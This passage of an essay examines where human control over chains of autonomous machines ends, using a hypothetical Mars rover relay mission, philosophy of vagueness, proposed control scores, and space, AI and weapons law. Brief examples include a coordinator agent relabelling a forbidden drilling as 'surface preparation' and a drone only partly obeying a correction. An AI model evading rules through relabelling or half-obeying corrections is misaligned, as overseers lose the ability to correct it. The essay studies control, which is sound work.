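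This kind of timer detects only silence. A mistaken command resets it just as a correct one does, and can also cut the link. In July 2023 NASA lost contact with Voyager 2 after a command to adjust its antenna contained a wrong parameter, according to Cosmos.

In a chain, the timer could fail in another way. The rover in the example mission gets its orders from the surface coordinator, which may go on sending them for months after the Earth team has lost contact with every node. Each order would reset the rover's timer and keep it from running out. To prevent this, the timer would have to reset only when the rover receives a message that the Earth team signed and the other nodes passed on unchanged. The team would also have to decide what the rover should do when the timer runs out. For example, it might keep driving and taking pictures but stop drilling.

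### Missions too far away to ask

How much a delay limits control depends on how fast things change. The feedback rule gives a rough idea of what a team could still correct at greater distances, if every message arrived and the team replied at once.

| Distance | Round trip | Shortest time constant that settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mars at its farthest | 48 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Voyager 1, with commands taking 22.5 hours | 45 hours | 29 hours |
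| Start of the Sun's focal region | 6.3 days | 4 days |
| Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 5.6 years |

The Sun's gravity bends passing light and focuses it, starting at about 548 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, so a telescope out there could use the Sun as a lens. In *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet* (2020), a study for NASA, Turyshev, Shao and colleagues calculate that a one-metre telescope could map a planet around another star in enough detail to show continents and oceans. They want small spacecraft with solar sails to get there in under 25 years and plan for a mission of about 50 years. At the speed they hope for, the spacecraft would be about 606 Earth–Sun distances away a little over two years after arrival, and from then on a signal would take more than a week to make the round trip.

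A week's delay matters little for choosing what to observe over the next decade, so people could keep real control of the scientific programme. The machines would handle pointing the telescopes, avoiding faults and sharing work between spacecraft. Turyshev and colleagues expect AI to run the mission almost autonomously, partly to save the cost of operators. In 2020 they rated most of the hardware as fairly mature, but put the combination of these technologies for autonomous operation in deep space at level three on NASA's nine-level readiness scale.

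Their design is also a chain. They would launch groups of small spacecraft, perhaps once a year, and use them as relays about 20 Earth–Sun distances apart. If messages had to go from each group to the next, a signal from the start of the focal region would need about 27 links. With memoryless relays and an 80% success rate per link, about one message in 400 would get through. Relays with memory would make such a chain far more practical, but someone on Earth would need to trust 50 years of processing by machines that nobody can inspect.

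Interstellar probes leave people with almost no feedback. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, observe that today's probes essentially wait for orders when they meet something new, which a probe at Alpha Centauri couldn't do. On arrival it would have to manoeuvre into a system with two Sun-like stars, release smaller probes and decide which of them transmits first. According to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, the engineer Alex Ellery thinks exploring such a system would take near-human capability, and that a fast flyby is probably the most people can expect without it. The article adds that nobody can test how an AI would behave over such a long trip.

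Hein and Baxter describe two kinds of probe that would leave people with different amounts of control. An "Explorer" would carry out a scientific programme that people had set in advance from telescope observations. It would stay close to their intentions, but Hein and Baxter think it would do very badly in surroundings unlike those it was trained for. They were writing in 2018 about systems trained once on fixed data, so newer AI may cope better. A "Philosopher" would devise its own research when it found something unexpected, within limits such as protecting other worlds from contamination. If it misread one of those limits, the team would find out more than four years later, and a correction would take another four years to arrive.

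## Whether there is a point at which control ends

A team that corrects a rover's route before sending it controls the route, but a team that would wait nearly nine years for a reply from its probe at Alpha Centauri doesn't control what the probe does this week. Control seems to end somewhere between those two cases, though an old form of argument appears to show that it never ends.

### An argument that control never ends

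Imagine that the example mission has 100 nodes instead of five, and that each handover loses 3% of the intent that reaches it. The argument goes like this:

1. The Earth team controls the ground planning agent, which gets its instructions directly from the team.
2. If the team controls one node, it also controls the next, because a 3% loss is too small to turn control into its absence.
3. Therefore the team controls every node in the chain.

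The hundredth node would act on less than 5% of what the team meant, so the conclusion that the team controls it is false. But it is hard to name the handover at which premise 2 fails. The argument also works in reverse. If the team doesn't control the hundredth node, and losing 3% at a handover never makes the difference, then the team doesn't control the ground planning agent either. The same argument applies to time, since one more hour without contact never seems to end control.

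This is a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The ancient version starts from the claims that one grain of wheat is not a heap and that adding a single grain never makes one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs an ordered series of cases, each only slightly different from the next, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last.

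The chain of 100 nodes meets these conditions, but the real example mission may not. The mission's five handovers keep about 86% of the intent, so its last node isn't clearly outside human control. Handovers can also differ greatly in how much intent they lose. When the deep-space relay holds back the reason for the north bank rule, that one step may lose more than the other four together. If so, premise 2 is false for an ordinary reason. A team should look for such a step before it turns to the paradox of the heap.

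The sorites paradox is still a practical danger. If a review board approves one more node every year, each time comparing the new chain with last year's, it could end up with a chain that it would have rejected at the start. Comparing each proposal with the original chain would help prevent this.

### Unknown lines, acceptable lines and degrees

Most philosophers who write about the sorites reject premise 2 or its equivalent, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

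*Epistemicists* think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, control ends at one particular handover, perhaps the 23rd, though even supporters admit that this is hard to believe. If such a boundary exists but people can't locate it exactly, they can know that a node is under control only if nodes slightly further along are under control too. Otherwise, they would be right only by luck in calling the node controlled. A regulator who wants to allow only chains that are known to be under control should therefore stop well short of the doubtful cases.

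*Supervaluationists* think people have never fully settled what a vague word means, so several exact definitions would be acceptable. Suppose the acceptable definitions of control place its end somewhere between the 10th handover and the 40th. The team then clearly controls the first 10 nodes and clearly doesn't control those after the 40th, but there is no settled answer for the nodes in between. A regulator could draw the line anywhere in that range without being wrong about control, but would need another reason for the choice, such as the harm an error could do.

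Critics find it odd that, on this view, it is true that some node is the last controlled one, because every acceptable definition has one, but not true of any particular node. The edges of the range also look too exact, since nothing special happens at the tenth handover or the 40th.

Other philosophers say that statements can be true to a degree. On this view, each use of premise 2 is almost true, but the many small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. This approach suits a regulator who wants to reduce a node's permissions gradually as control weakens. But somebody has to justify the numbers assigned to the degrees, and some cases may not fit on one scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two patches of colour can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and neither need be redder than the other. Likewise, one rover might understand the team well but be out of reach, while another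 understands less but answers within minutes.

Regulators may not need to choose between these theories. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that the theories matter less to law than many scholars think. He discusses a sorites argument that nobody can ever break a rule against driving on bald tyres, because losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. Courts enforce such rules anyway. He also holds that a judge who believes in hidden sharp boundaries can still consider a law's purpose in a doubtful case, because that purpose may help determine what the law's words mean.

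A more precise phrase than "meaningful human control" wouldn't remove the difficulty either. *Vagueness in Law* (2016) attributes the problem to how law relates to the continuously varying things it applies to, rather than to vague wording. Somebody still has to decide where to draw the line, whatever phrase is used.

Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that whoever draws a line needs to know what it will be used for. He imagines 100 women lined up by height and someone who has to mark where the tall ones begin. The task makes little sense until that person knows whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or fit to play professional basketball. Jurors face the same problem when they must separate murder from manslaughter by how reckless a driver was, usually without knowing what sentence each verdict carries. An expert panel would face it too if asked whether the team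 meaningfully controls the fifth node without being told whether a "no" would lead to an extra report or a ban on drilling.

### Time to intervene

One purpose of a line is to make sure that people can prevent serious harm. For this purpose, control over a decision lasts as long as

T_harm > T_detect + T_report + T_decide + T_command + T_act

T_harm is the time from the machine's decision, or from the start of a fault, to irreversible harm. The terms on the right are the times needed to detect the problem, get a report to Earth, decide what to do, get a command back and have the machine carry it out. This is the *timely intervention* criterion. Calvert reports that in 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed "a potential for timely intervention" among the basic requirements for autonomous weapons.

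The signalling terms include waiting time as well as travel time, because planners have to finish before a satellite passes over the rover, as Solar Daily reports.

Spacecraft engineers already divide work in roughly this way. According to NASA slides on robotic missions, people on the ground can handle most faults on spacecraft orbiting Earth, but a spacecraft in deep space has to handle many faults itself.

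Suppose the rover in the example mission touches a rock with its drill 30 minutes after choosing it, and contamination is permanent from the first touch. When Mars is farthest away, a signal takes 48 minutes to make the round trip. The team can't intervene in time, even if every relay works and somebody decides at once.

Now suppose a planning error makes the rover use five percentage points more battery charge each sol than it regains. It starts 40 points above the minimum it needs to stay warm, so the team has eight sols to fix the problem. If the team takes one sol to notice the trend in the daily report, one to decide what to cut and one to get a new plan working, it has five sols to spare.

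The time to harm is partly a design choice. Engineers could make the rover send a picture of its chosen rock and wait two sols before drilling, which would satisfy the inequality on a normal day. But if the rover then drilled unless somebody objected, it would also drill when a lost link kept objections from reaching it. The pause protects the rock only if the rover cannot drill without a signed approval from Earth.

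An archer is a counterexample to the whole criterion. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes an expert who sets up a shot, senses the changing wind and fires during a lull. She has meaningful control even though she can't call the arrow back. The example, like Wood's case for control in advance, is less persuasive for a rover that acts months after people last looked at the ground. The criterion is therefore most useful where preparation can go out of date.

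### Intent, responsibility and recovery

Under the *fidelity* criterion, control lasts as long as enough of the team's intent survives to govern the action. If "enough" means 90%, control in the example mission ends between the Mars orbiter, which retains about 91%, and the surface coordinator, which retains about 89%. If it means 85%, the whole chain passes. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either threshold. An average can also hide the loss of the most important rule, so a regulator would do better to apply this test to each important rule separately.

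Fidelity may not amount to control. *Normative Epistemology* also imagines an arrow with automatic stabilisers that return it to the path a person programmed. According to the paper, nobody controls this arrow, though it does what a person intended. One could reply that the person controlled it by programming the path, which returns to the dispute about control in advance. In either case, fidelity alone doesn't let people act on a change of mind.

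Under the *traceability* criterion, control lasts as long as people can identify someone who understood and accepted the delegation. This criterion uses the tracing condition to mark where control ends. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes meeting the condition with "advance control directives", which people would prepare before deploying an autonomous system. The chapter deliberately leaves the question of meaningful control open and concentrates on who is responsible.

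Suppose a mission manager tests all five nodes together and accepts responsibility for them. After launch, a company updates the software that chooses rocks, and nobody on the team studies the change. Traceability then fails at the rover, regardless of how close Mars is or how much of the team's intent reaches the rover.

*Recoverability* means that people can restore their authority afterwards. They must be able to reach the machine, find out its state and make it follow new orders. Voyager's team has done this several times, though once it took months. AstroForge's planned spacecraft, which takes no commands, would fail this test from the moment of separation. The example mission passes at every node as long as each one still accepts signed orders from Earth. After a bad first hole, the team can forbid a second, but regaining authority over the rover doesn't remove the contamination from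 the rock.

### One rover, two decisions

When applied to the whole chain, the criteria put the end of control at different points. Control ends at the surface coordinator under fidelity with a 90% limit, at the rover under traceability, and nowhere under recoverability. Under timely intervention, the answer depends on what the rover is deciding. The table uses the same assumptions for two of the rover's decisions.

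| Criterion | Daily power budget | Drilling a rock the rover chose |
|---|---|---|
| Timely intervention | Met: eight sols to harm, three to respond | Not met: 30 minutes to harm, at least 48 to respond |
| Fidelity (90%) | Met if the battery limits arrive as exact numbers | Not met: about 86% of the intent remains |
| Traceability | Met: an engineer set the limits and answers for them | Not met: nobody on the team studied the new software |
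| Recoverability | Met unless the battery fails completely | Met for the rover, but not for the rock |

So the team can be in control of the same rover's power budget but not of its drilling. Perseverance's team divides decisions in a similar way. According to slides from JPL (2025), the rover's On Board Planner manages energy within minimum and maximum battery charges that operators set. Operators used to leave large margins, which the rover often didn't need, because activity times and temperatures are hard to predict from Earth. But scientists and engineers chose the target when the rover was about to grind away the surface of a rock. They picked one called Montepezat for the next sol after three instruments had examined the candidates, according to Energy Daily.

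However, the class that passes is the routine power budget, since "power" as a whole would be too broad. The NASA slides list battery charge among the constraints that can rule out human intervention in deep space. If a short circuit drained the battery in an hour, the rover would have to respond itself.

### Do thresholds belong to classes of decision?

The two decisions suggest that a *control threshold* should apply to a class of decisions rather than to a machine or a whole chain. This also fits Kolber's advice, because whoever draws the line knows what it is for. There are good objections to this approach, however.

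A series of permitted actions can lead to a result that nobody approved. In *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing military AI agents, Sahoo (2026) warns that minor, individually authorised actions can together cross a point of no return. The rover might drive down a sandy slope over several sols, staying within its power budget on each drive. Each drive looks reversible until the rover no longer has enough charge to climb out.

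Sahoo's remedy is an *irreversibility budget*. Every action scores from zero (reading a database, for example) to one (something nobody can undo). When the total reaches a limit a commander has set, the agent must stop and get new authorisation from a person. This would work well for holes, since a budget of three would stop the rover after the third. But a forbidden hole on the north bank would use no more of the budget than a permitted one elsewhere, so the team would still need the ban. The slope is also a problem for the budget, because each short drive could score close to zero.

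Somebody also has to decide which class an action belongs to. If the surface coordinator decides, it could avoid the rule about drilling by calling a shallow hole "surface preparation". Engineers can reduce the risk by tying a class to hardware, so that the drill motor gets no power without a signed order, but they can't do this for every rule. Endicott (1997) argues that vagueness can't be eliminated from law, but that it makes only some legal requirements indeterminate. Similarly, an instruction such as "do not run the drill" can be clear even if "do not disturb valuable ground" never is.

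Dividing decisions into classes also divides knowledge among specialists. A power engineer and a geologist might both miss that a low battery makes the rover choose the nearest rock over the best one, so someone also has to understand the whole chain. If someone does, thresholds by class are still better than one verdict on the whole rover, which would either give it too much freedom to drill or stop it from managing its own battery.

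### Scales instead of a single line

Some researchers want to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. In *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe five levels of autonomy. The views are their own, not the university's.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decide directly |
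| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Decide, relying partly on the system |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Design and authorise it beforehand |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversee it away from the moment of action |

For each level, they also list an effect on human thinking, a risk and the kind of engagement people need. At level 3, for example, people think less deeply about the task and may slip into passive monitoring, so the organisation should enforce regular reviews.

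The table describes how people are involved in a decision. It has no method for scoring a system, and Annett and Giordano offer no data showing that the levels predict failures. AEGIS and the example mission's rover would both be at about level 4, since both select targets within limits that people set. Yet AEGIS barely marks a rock, while the example rover's drill can ruin a site for a later mission. Annett and Giordano say that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They also recommend compulsory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, so their scale doesn't replace fixed limits.

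Calvert describes similar ladders for driving and robotic surgery. Manheim and Homewood cite critics who say these ladders fail to account for lost awareness, changes of context and misplaced trust. They think the ladders focus on who decides and acts, and neglect how people make sense of a situation beforehand. Zhu and Cai would consider separately how much authority an agent has, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly it affects the world. On their account, a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures may deserve more trust than a seemingly harmless agent with unrestricted access to a network.

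Sahoo goes further and proposes a number, the *Control Quality Score*. It is the lowest of six measures, each on a scale from zero to one:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much a correction changes the agent's behaviour, compared with the intended change
- how closely the agent and the operator agree about key facts
- how much of the irreversibility budget remains
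- how recently the agent and the operator compared their states
- what share of a group of agents is responsive and behaving coherently

Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, a person must authorise each action unless the agents are protecting themselves. Below 0.2, the agents go into a safe state.

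Taking the lowest measure prevents a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another. But the measure of interpretation is an average over test instructions, so an agent that understood 99 instructions perfectly and completely reversed the north bank rule would still score 0.99.

The measure of recent contact falls steadily from one to zero as the time since the last comparison approaches a chosen maximum. If the rover makes contact once a sol and the maximum is one sol, it would lose permission to drill about 10 hours after each contact and enter a safe state after about 20. To keep it operating normally until the next contact, the team would have to set the maximum above five sols. So by choosing the maximum, the team decides how long the rover may act alone, and it can't use the score to justify that choice.

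Sahoo illustrates the system with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. False sensor data mislead three of them, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. When the commander corrects them, one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. The score falls to 0.58, and the drones may then take only reversible actions. After a partial reset of that drone's beliefs and a scheduled check, the score recovers to 0.86.

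The example shows how the parts could fit together, but its numbers also reveal some problems. Sahoo attributes the score's fall to 0.58 to the half-obeyed correction, but the lowest measure at that point is disagreement about facts, at 0.58, while the response to correction stands at 0.67. The score would have been the same if the drone had obeyed completely and the disagreement had remained. Late in the mission, the remaining irreversibility budget is 0.71, yet the final score of 0.86 requires it to be at least 0.86. Since spending in this system only accumulates, somebody must have enlarged the budget, which the story doesn't mention. Enlarging it would raise the score without undoing anything the drones had done.

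Sahoo acknowledges that the measures "require empirical calibration". Neither Sahoo nor Annett and Giordano report a trial in which people with a better score or level prevented more failures. For now, a score of 0.7 summarizes several design choices and shouldn't count as a measurement of control.

Scales have one advantage over a single line, which is that a small mistake in setting them does little damage. Kolber calls a rule *smooth* if a small change in the facts leads to a small change in the result, and *bumpy* if it can lead to a very large change or none at all. Under a smooth rule, a mission could let the rover drive 200 metres a sol when its information is fresh and gradually reduce this as the silence continues. Drilling is harder to treat this way, because a rover with a score of 0.61 could make a permanent hole and one with 0.59 could not. The team can vary the number of holes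 it allows, but it needs a definite rule for each one.

### Counting handovers and days

The simplest rules would set a limit that anyone can count to, such as three handovers or ten days without contact. An inspector could count the handovers on a diagram of the chain and the days in a communications log. Nobody would need to measure intent or argue about what the rover understood.

These proxies are wrong in predictable cases. A limit of three handovers would forbid a chain of four relays that repeat every word, but allow a chain of two in which the first node drops the reason for the north bank rule. A limit of ten days would stop a healthy rover that was only photographing clouds, but let another drill into the wrong rock an hour after it lost contact.

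A regulator might still prefer a crude rule to a subtle one because people can check it. The crude rule works better if its limit comes from one of the criteria and applies to one class of decision. In the power example, the rover has eight sols before irreversible harm, and the team needs three to respond. In the worst case, the fault begins just as contact ends, so contact must resume in less than five sols. A rule could require the rover to switch to a low-power routine after four sols without a signed message from Earth.

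That limit would need revising as the battery aged or the seasons changed, since both affect how quickly the charge runs down. It would also be useless for drilling, where the rover can do permanent damage within 30 minutes. The team would do better to require a signed approval for every hole, however recent its last contact with the rover.

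## Who draws the line under present rules

None of the main international rules on space, AI or weapons limits how many handovers a task may go through or how many days a machine may act without contact. Most assign a person or body to approve or supervise a system, and leave them to decide how much human control is enough. The few numerical limits apply to other things, such as the risk to people under a rocket's path or the number of bacteria on a Mars lander.

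### Responsibility for private spacecraft

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. A company's activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The United States would answer directly for the example mission if NASA ran it. If a company ran it, a government would have to authorise the mission and keep supervising it after launch.

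The treaty doesn't define supervision, so each government decides what to demand of its companies. Whether a company must keep a live link to its spacecraft is open to dispute, but the wording of Article VI fits better with the view that it need not. The article requires the state to supervise the company, and an official can do that by reading the mission's data and checking that the company keeps to its licence. One argument for requiring a link is that supervision is pointless if an official discovers a danger and the company can do nothing about it. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft also retains "jurisdiction and control" over it, but this most naturally means legal authority, since a state doesn't lose it when a satellite stops working.

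On the looser reading, a government could license AstroForge's planned spacecraft, which will take no commands, if officials examined the design before launch and monitored the results. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the government would have control until launch and only oversight afterwards.

The treaty has no rule for machines that delegate to each other. Suppose a company from one country runs the Mars orbiter and a company from another runs the rover. Each government answers for its own company, but the orbiter chose the site and the rover chose the rock, so each government could say the other was mainly responsible for the hole. The contaminated rock might not give anyone a claim for damages. The Liability Convention of 1972 covers death, injury and harm to property, and the rock may not be anyone's property, since under the Outer Space Treaty no state can claim the north bank as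 its territory.

Article VI can also make a state responsible for too much. Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, compare it with the usual test in international law for whether a state has used force through a private group, which requires the state to have had "effective control" over the group. Article VI, read literally, sets a much lower threshold. If a company's spacecraft malfunctioned and wrecked another country's satellite, the company's government could in theory be treated as having used force, or even as having started an armed conflict, without knowing anything about it.

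Massingham and Stephens think this would be bad policy and look for a way to avoid it. The law of armed conflict may not apply to situations that result from a mistake, and a machine's malfunction could count as one. But they ask what the mistake would be if a state never required a failsafe. They found no state practice on whether or how to attribute an autonomous act in space to a state.

State responsibility is therefore a poor substitute for the tracing condition. It makes a government answer for the rover, but it doesn't require anyone in that government to have understood what the rover would do.

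Space lawyers have started to work on the gap. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) examines how the space treaties, radio rules and export controls apply to AI. It also considers a United Nations resolution on AI in space and a working group on its governance. The paper is not binding, and the institute's president describes it as a contribution to a "nascent" international discussion rather than a formal position.

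### Licences for new kinds of mission

Countries put Article VI into practice through national licences. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio transmissions, and a third agency licenses private cameras that photograph the Earth. None has clear authority over everything a private rover might do on Mars. In August 2025, an executive order required the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise individual missions that Article VI covers but existing licences don't.

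The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules meant to apply from 2030. It mainly covers safety in orbit (including collisions and debris), resilience against cyberattacks, and environmental effects. The Act would make licensing more uniform, but that would not settle how far one spacecraft may delegate to another.

Case-by-case licensing fits the view that a control threshold applies to a class of decisions. An official could set separate conditions for a rover's power budget and its drilling. However, the official would rely heavily on the company's description of the system, and another government might approve the same mission without those conditions.

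### The power to silence a transmitter

One international rule does require a kind of command link. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, require space stations to carry "devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand". A telecommand is an order sent by radio. A "space station" here is any radio station on an object beyond most of the Earth's atmosphere, including one on a Mars rover. The rule is meant to stop faulty transmitters from drowning out other people's signals.

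A spacecraft that transmits but can't receive commands doesn't seem able to comply with the international rule. A timer that switched the transmitter off after a year wouldn't be a telecommand, and it couldn't respond to interference that started in the first week. National rules can be looser. The US Federal Communications Commission's rule for commercial satellites has long accepted battery life and timing devices, as well as commands from the ground, as ways to end transmissions. A company might therefore get an American licence for a design that conflicts with the wording of the international rule. The ITU doesn't license spacecraft, so in practice the government that issues the licence decides.

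Even a spacecraft with a working receiver can't obey "immediately" if the command takes minutes or hours to reach it. The rule also doesn't specify the command's route, so a command sent through four relays that make their own decisions could satisfy the rule, although any of them might delay it.

The telecommand rule gives people very little control over anything except the radio. A rover that has stopped transmitting can go on drilling, and the team would have no way of knowing. Compliance with the rule is therefore not evidence that people control the mission.

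### Stopping a system and its sub-agents

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The article is titled "Human oversight", but rejecting the system's output and stopping it are forms of control.

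The act sets no score or minimum level for human control. The measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider, the company that develops the system, either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer must then assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider also assesses its own compliance. So the provider largely decides how much human control is enough, though public authorities can investigate later and change that decision.

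These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

Article 14 gives no guidance on agents that use sub-agents. Suppose a recruitment agent has one sub-agent summarise job applications and another rank the summaries. A personnel officer sees the ranking and can reject it. But if the first sub-agent left out every foreign degree, she couldn't tell from her screen. Even if she pressed a stop button, the sub-agents might still finish the work they had already received.

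The sensible reading is that all three agents form one high-risk system, which she must be able to oversee as a whole. This works if the provider chose the sub-agents beforehand, because Article 25 requires the provider to have written agreements with its component suppliers so that it gets the information it needs. It works badly if the agent finds a new sub-agent online during a task, because nobody has an agreement with that sub-agent's supplier and the provider's assessment couldn't have covered it.

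The example mission would probably fall outside Article 14. Mars exploration isn't on the high-risk list, and the act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

### Human judgment over weapons

The US military has a more demanding approval procedure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases by shooting down incoming missiles.

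A change to an approved weapon can require a new review, for instance if its algorithms or intended surroundings become so different that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A similar rule for NASA's rovers would have required a review of the unstudied update to the example rover's rock-choosing software.

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, notes that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 version defines "appropriate". The directive's limits on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete an attack within a period and area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The Pentagon's research chief also oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Commanders and engineers therefore have to work out the real limits for each weapon.

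In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from attacking targets no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 version drops that sentence from its list of weapons that can skip senior review. Instead, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would have such a mode, so it would normally need the senior officials' approval. The rule about breaking off an attack also matters for a drone that has lost its link, because it can't ask its operator for input.

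The directive's main weakness for chains is that it doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapon systems. For example, an unarmed drone might find a vehicle, a software agent on the ground might classify it as hostile, and a missile launcher might receive the coordinates. The agent may have made the most important decision, but whether the directive covers it depends on whether officials count the agent as part of the weapon system or as a separate tool. The directive also covers only the Defense Department, so it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

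### Changes in Washington in 2026

The 2023 wording of Directive 3000.09 may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum "could also herald a major change in autonomous warfighting policy".

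The memorandum defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This combines oversight with control, which is better than either alone. But the definition sets no limit on how long the corrective action may take. A commander might satisfy it by correcting a drone within a second or after its next landing.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from quietly replacing one node's software. It would also prevent a supplier that saw its own model doing something dangerous from switching it off, unless the government agreed. The memorandum puts responsibility on commanders and the heads of agencies.

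The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reporters who read it found a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as the reverse, with a human starting each action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the chapter, which is about what may come later. If such systems are adopted, people would move from control towards oversight, and would keep control only if they had enough time and power to intervene.

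Military spacecraft have even less specific guidance. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* criticises the US Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 for defining orbital warfare without settling what an autonomous craft may decide or who answers for it. The article's example is an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to dodge an approaching craft. It says the distance makes human approval impossible, but this is wrong because a radio signal gets there in about an eighth of a second. Analysing the threat and getting permission from superiors takes much longer, but the Space Force could shorten its approval process or let a more junior officer decide. Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, because an enemy who blocks the link prevents human approval however fast the process is.

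### The weapons talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each state applies the general law of armed conflict and its own policies. States have discussed a common rule for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference ended early on November 21, 2026, with states agreeing to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but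 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October. The Red Cross's view better reflects what changed in law, since states have agreed to write something but not to make it binding.

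The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could greatly affect delegation chains, because testing each node separately doesn't show how the nodes will behave together. But negotiators would have to decide whether "unpredictable" applies to a single weapon or to everything that helped choose its target.

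### Rockets that can destroy themselves

Regulators let machines make some drastic decisions within limits that people approve beforehand. For decades, a safety officer watched each American rocket launch and could send a command to destroy the rocket if it veered off course and could kill people on the ground. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system that makes this decision on board. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 cargo flight in February 2017.

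Before launch, engineers load the system with boundaries and rules. During the flight, it calculates the rocket's position and speed from its own tracking data and compares them with the rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system ends the flight without needing anyone's approval, by shutting down the engines or blowing up the vehicle.

For commercial launches, the FAA sets the acceptable risk. The expected number of casualties among the public may not exceed one in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one person may not exceed one in a million. The launch company works out boundaries that meet these limits, and the FAA checks its analysis before granting a licence. At military launch sites such as Cape Canaveral, Space Force safety staff also have a say. The people who want the rocket to fly therefore don't make the final decision on when it must be destroyed.

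This is a strong precedent for Wood's idea of control in advance. The limit is a number, somebody outside the company checks it, and the termination system assesses the flight independently of the guidance computer. But the conditions are unusually favourable. Powered flight lasts minutes, the locations of cities are fixed, and stopping is nearly always the right response when an uncrewed rocket is heading for one. A rover works for years on ground that can collapse, and stopping is sometimes dangerous.

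### Spores on a spacecraft

Planetary protection rules come closer to the example mission because they already limit contamination on Mars. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has translated this requirement into numerical limits.

| Mission | Main limit in COSPAR's policy |
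|---|---|
| Mars lander that isn't looking for life | 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre |
| Mars orbiter | No more than a 1% chance of hitting Mars within 20 years of launch, and 5% within 50 years |
| Mission to Jupiter's moon Europa | Less than a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean under the ice |

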